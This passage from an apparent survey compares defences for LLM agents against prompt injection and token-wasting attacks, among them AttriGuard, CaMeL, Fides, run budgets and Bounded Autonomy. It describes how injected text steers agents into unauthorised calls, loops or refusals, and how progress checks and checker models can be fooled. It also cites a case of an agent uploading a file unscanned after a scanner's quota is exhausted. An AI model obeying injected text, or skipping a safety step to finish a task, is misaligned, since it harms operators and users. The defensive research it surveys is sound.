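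The researchers compared the full method with four other defences on AgentDojo. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B against the strongest of their three attacks, which presents the attacker's instructions as an important message.

| Defence | User's tasks completed, no attack | User's tasks completed under attack | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 66.0% | 29.8% |
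| Marking outside text | 80.4% | 66.8% | 25.1% |
| Repeating the user's request after each result | 77.3% | 68.0% | 16.9% |
| Preselecting the tools needed | 72.2% | 65.5% | 7.9% |
| Separate injection detector | 37.1% | 36.3% | 6.3% |
| Parsing and cleaning tool results | 45.4% | 47.4% | 0.1% |

Marking barely helped, while parsing and cleaning stopped nearly every attack. But the agent with parsing and cleaning completed only 45% of tasks when nobody attacked it, while the undefended agent completed 66% under attack. An operator who cares only about finishing tasks would do better without the defence. The gap was smaller on gpt-oss-120b, at 48% and 56%. The attacks in this test tried to make the agent call unauthorised tools, not to slow it down or stop it from responding.

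*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) sets a more useful standard, under which a defence fails if it detects the injection but the agent doesn't complete the user's task. Eight of the 41 defences in Wang and colleagues' review would have trouble meeting this standard, because they reject the whole run when they find injected text.

### Checking each action before it runs

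Other defences check what the agent is about to do instead of the text it reads. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a proposed tool call comes from the user's request or from outside text. The software rewrites the earlier tool results to keep their information but weaken anything that could direct the agent, then runs the model again on the otherwise unchanged history. If the model proposes much the same call, the user's request probably explains it. If the call disappears or changes substantially, the software attributes the original call to the outside text and blocks it.

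Across four models and two benchmarks, none of the fixed attacks succeeded against the defence. With it in place, the agents lost about 3% of their usefulness and used about twice as many tokens. When attackers could adapt their text to the defence, they succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5. Adaptive attackers succeeded in 29.5–82% of cases against other defences that had done well on the fixed attacks.

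This check runs only when the model proposes a tool call, so there is nothing to test when an agent leaves an invoice unpaid. He and colleagues also exclude attacks that work entirely through text, such as one that biases a review. That would exclude refusals and unreadable answers too.

The same comparison could in principle show whether the text stopped the agent from making a payment. When the agent finishes, the software could repeat the last step with the weakened text and check whether a payment call appears. But a genuine hold would cause the same difference as a false one, so the software would still need to look for confirmation in an official record, as in Verify-Before-Abstain.

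AttriGuard might stop some loops. If a tool's progress notice is the agent's only reason for making another call, the agent may drop the call when AttriGuard weakens the notice. Calls that follow up on a list of related topics would be harder to stop, because the user asked the agent to investigate and the list looks like ordinary information.

Checking every action also makes every run more expensive. If an attack multiplies the cost of a run by *A* and affects a share *f* of runs, the average run costs

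1 + *f*(*A* − 1)

times as much as normal. Doubling the cost of all runs is therefore as expensive as an attack that multiplies the cost of 1% of them by 101. This may be a reasonable price for preventing theft, but it is a poor way to save tokens.

### Plans written before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, a design from 2025, separates planning from untrusted data. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) explains that a model turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads anything from outside, and an interpreter then runs it. A second, quarantined model reads the outside text, and its findings can fill in the program's variables but can't add a step. In tests by He and colleagues, no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but the agent lost about 20% of its usefulness and used about five times as many tokens.

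A fixed plan prevents some availability attacks. The plan for comparing three hotels might be a program that fetches three pages, extracts a price from each and writes a table. Injected text that tells the agent to look up fifty related hotels has no effect, because the program contains no step for it.

However, the guarantee only covers which steps can run, not whether they produce anything useful. The quarantined model still reads the hotel's page, so the page could lead it to work on a decoy puzzle or return no price. If the program repeats a step for every item in a list, an attacker who can add items to the list can make the program run longer.

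*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents and notes that outside data can still determine which branch of a plan the program takes. An attacker could use this to steer the program into a branch that abandons the task. The paper also discusses a formal guarantee called termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. "Termination-insensitive" means the guarantee doesn't cover whether the program finishes, so it can't rule out an attack that keeps the program running or stops it early.

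Advance planning is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), such plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The paper's system kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance. If the program runs through the whole plan without success, the task fails.

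They also added checks that compare the quarantined model's reading of the screen with the page's code or with another model's reading. If a check detects a possible attack, the system halts and gives the user a record of the run. An attacker could therefore stop the agent by triggering a check.

A related design, Fides, plans one step at a time and hides the outside data from the planner. Foerster and colleagues point out that nothing then guarantees that a run will end, so they limited their version to 15 screen actions and 70 function calls of any kind. The Fides paper, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), states that the design does not protect against injections that only change the text of an answer. An injected request to answer in a cipher would be one example.

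### Limits on a whole run

None of these methods reliably keeps an agent from doing too much work, so operators also need limits that hold when the model has been misled. Different limits stop different attacks. One is a run budget, which software outside the model enforces. It caps the tokens, tool calls, time or money that a whole task can use.

| Limit | What it bounds | What can still happen |
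|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per call | One very long answer or decoy | Many calls that each stay under the cap |
| Tokens or money per run | Long tool chains and rereading of the history | The agent stops before it finishes |
| Tool calls per run | False errors and requests for one more step | A few calls to very expensive tools |
| Depth of follow-up lookups | Lists that lead to more lists | One very long list |
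| Size of each tool result | Oversized documents | The software cuts text that the user needed |
| Time per tool call and per run | Pages that never finish loading | Expensive work within the time limit |
| Progress check | Repeated calls that change nothing | A hostile tool that reports false progress |

Limits on how much work an agent can do in a run don't help when injected text makes it refuse or skip an action, because such a run usually takes less work than normal.

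Some limits work only in combination. An agent limited to two rounds of follow-ups can still make 2,551 lookups if every lookup returns 50 new topics, so it also needs a limit on the number of calls.

Limits on result size matter more than they might seem to, because a tool result is billed again on every later turn that it stays in the history. A 20,000-token result that stays for 30 more turns adds 600,000 input tokens. Cutting it to 2,000 tokens reduces that to 60,000. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) treats this repeated charge as the central weakness. Its controls limit how much tool output the history keeps, how fast the history grows and how much the agent can spend. They also compress old results and check the agent's progress before authorising more spending. The paper's scan of existing software code found few signs of such safeguards.

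A progress check can be fooled if the attacker controls the evidence it uses. In the tool-server attack in *Beyond Max Tokens*, the step number rises during the run, so a check that looks only for changes in the tool's replies would register progress. A check against a source that the attacker can't edit, such as the company's order database, would be harder to fool.

An operator can also stop an agent when its behaviour looks unusual. *OTora* (2026) tested this on a shopping agent running Llama-3.1-70B, with 50 tasks. The software ended a run if the model wrote more reasoning tokens in any turn than

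*μ* + *cσ*

where *μ* is the average for normal turns, *σ* is their standard deviation and *c* sets how strict the rule is. With *c* = 1.5, the attack still succeeded in 58% of runs and the rule stopped 28% of normal tasks. With *c* = 1, the attack succeeded in 38% of runs, but nearly half of the normal tasks failed.

Part of the problem is that every turn gives the rule another chance to make a mistake. If token counts followed a bell curve, a normal turn would exceed the limit about 6.7% of the time with *c* = 1.5. In a task with five turns, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

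1 − (1 − 0.067)^5 ≈ 29%

which is close to the measured rate, though real token counts probably don't follow a bell curve. A budget for the whole run makes fewer mistakes of this kind because short turns can offset a long one. The researchers also tried discarding tool results that seemed irrelevant to the task, but this had little effect because they had optimised the injected text to look relevant.

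### How Bounded Autonomy sets and enforces a budget

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) combined most of these limits in one system. The agent chooses how to do the work, while separate software called the host sets the agent's token limit and determines whether the work is finished.

Before a run starts, the host divides the task into subtasks and fixes their order and the tools each may use. The agent can't add subtasks, so it can't obtain more tokens by splitting up its work. The host marks a subtask as complete based on the application's own records, such as the status of an order, and not on claims by the agent or a tool that the work is done. This check could also reveal a missing payment, although the experiments covered only attacks that waste tokens.

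The host gives each subtask a single token budget, based on earlier runs without an attack. The budget has to be larger than the number of tokens the agent normally uses, because every call reserves tokens for the longest output it might produce. For a subtask with several calls, the credit needed is

*Y* = max{ Σ *c*(*j*), max over *j* of [*c*(1) + … + *c*(*j* − 1) + *q*(*j*)] }

where *c*(*j*) is the number of tokens that call *j* used and *q*(*j*) is the number it reserved. Suppose three calls use 5,000, 6,000 and 7,000 tokens, or 18,000 in total. If the last call has 6,000 input tokens and a cap of 16,000 output tokens, it reserves 22,000. The agent therefore needs 11,000 + 22,000 = 33,000 tokens of credit to do 18,000 tokens of work. A high output cap leaves more room for normal variation, but also more for an attacker to waste.

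The host finds the subtask that used the most tokens in each training task and takes the 95th percentile of these token counts. It then corrects the estimate using tasks left out of the training set and adds 2%. Once the host has granted a budget, retrying or making a new plan doesn't renew it. If every retry received another 40,000 tokens, ten retries could use 400,000.

All model and tool calls pass through a gateway that the agent can't bypass. The gateway reserves tokens before each model call, then counts the tokens used toward the run's limit and releases the rest. A run therefore can't exceed its token limit, provided that every call passes through the gateway and the model provider enforces the output cap. In the experiments, the gateway also limited each run to 100 model calls and 400 tool calls.

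A tenth of the run's tokens go into a separate recovery pool. If a subtask uses up its budget, repeats itself without progress or hits a temporary fault, the host can freeze the work and restart it from the last state it confirmed. The new attempt leaves out any tool results the host withheld as unsafe. A run can have at most three recovery attempts, and even a successful one doesn't refill the pool. If it did, an attacker could get more tokens for the agent to waste by causing more failures.

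### What the budget saved

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of mostly customer-service work. They compared the system with an agent that had the same subtasks but none of the new controls. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-Flash at the highest intensity of each attack.

| Attack | Average tokens, baseline | Average tokens, Bounded Autonomy | Change in share of tasks completed |
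|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179.4K | 179.8K | None (76% for both) |
| Oversized tool results | 912.8K | 219.3K or less | Down 3 percentage points |
| Persistent context growth | 274.7K | 212.8K | Down 14 points, from 57% to 43% |
| False errors | 218.3K | 207.2K | Up 5 points, from 43% to 48% |

The system worked best against oversized results. The attack added 512 KiB of repetitive text (roughly 131,000 tokens at four characters per token) to one result. The baseline used about 733,000 more tokens than on a clean run, which suggests it processed the text five or six times. With the new controls, token use stayed between 201,400 and 219,300 however large the result was.

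A fixed budget saved little under false errors because the test included at most four per task, so the attack raised the baseline's token use by only 22%. A hostile tool could return errors for as long as the agent kept calling it, and a fixed budget would then save much more.

Persistent context growth, in which up to four long messages told the agent to keep complete records and carry them forward, was the most difficult attack to limit. The controls reduced the number of tokens by 22.5%, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. Dividing tokens by the share of tasks completed gives about 495,000 tokens per completed task for Bounded Autonomy, slightly more than the baseline's 482,000. The researchers also delivered the extra messages as if they came from the user, which an attacker with only a web page couldn't normally do.

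The results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were similar. The controls reduced the number of tokens from about 720,000 to 186,000 under the largest tool results, but the agent completed fewer tasks than the baseline under the strongest versions of the other two attacks.

The design suits companies whose tasks follow known steps and leave records that software can check. It would be harder to apply to a research assistant, because nobody knows in advance how many sources a question needs and no database records whether the answer is complete.

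### An unfinished task may be enough for the attacker

A budget turns an unlimited bill into an unfinished task. An attacker who wants to cost the operator money gains at most the unused part of the budget, but one who wants to disrupt the service may still succeed. If a task normally uses *C* tokens and has a budget of *B*, the attacker has to waste more than

*B* − *C*

tokens to stop it from finishing. Suppose *C* is 180,000. With a budget of 200,000, wasting a little over 20,000 tokens is enough. With a budget of a million, the attacker has to waste 820,000, but each attacked run can cost more than five times as much as a normal one. Tightening the budget protects the operator's money and makes the user's task easier to interrupt.

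A tight limit on each run can still protect other users. If many agents share a daily quota, one agent without a limit can use it all and leave the others unable to work. The limit confines the loss to tasks in which an agent encountered the injected text.

### Recovery and handing over to a person

Recovery made a large difference in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The table gives the share of tasks the Qwen agent completed, averaged over all attack intensities.

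| Attack | Without recovery | With recovery | Share of the recovery pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized tool results | 23% | 64% | 19% |
| Persistent context growth | 21% | 58% | 39% |
| False errors | 31% | 55% | 32% |

Without recovery, the limits would have reduced availability more than the attacks did. The unprotected baseline still completed 57% of tasks under the strongest version of persistent context growth. An operator who adds hard stops to an existing agent should also decide what happens after a stop.

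Before retrying, the agent should discard the result that used up the budget or get the information from another source. It should also keep the work that the software has confirmed, and check whether an interrupted payment or email went through before repeating it. In Chen and colleagues' system, the host doesn't let the agent repeat an action if it can't establish what happened the first time.

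The agent also shouldn't finish the task by skipping a safety step. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of a company agent that must scan files before uploading them. An attacker uses up the scanning service's shared quota, while the upload service keeps working. An agent that puts finishing the task first might upload the file unscanned. According to the paper, the agent should complete the task only if another legitimate route exists, such as a second approved scanner. Otherwise it should leave the upload unfinished, which means the attacker has still disrupted the work.

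A person can often resolve a problem that the agent can't, but to do so quickly, they need to know which steps are complete, which limit stopped the run and which outside text the agent was reading at the time. If they see only "budget exceeded", they may raise the limit and run the same attack again.

An attacker can also overload human reviewers. If each case takes five minutes to review, 100 false alarms take more than eight hours. Grouping cases that involve the same email or web page would help, because reviewers could then settle them all with one decision.

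Using a second model for the review doesn't fully solve the problem. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model that checks an agent can itself be slowed. The operator must then choose between stopping the work when the check doesn't finish (failing closed) and letting it continue unchecked (failing open).

Whether an agent should fail open or fail closed depends on the action. If the agent is only reading public pages to write a summary, failing open risks a poor summary, and the user can still check its sources. If it is about to transfer money or delete files, failing closed is usually safer, but the operator has to plan for the delay. A hospital or a power company may have tasks for which neither choice is acceptable, because both a wrong action and a late one could hurt people. Those tasks need a way to continue without the agent, such as a staff member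 who can do the work by hand.
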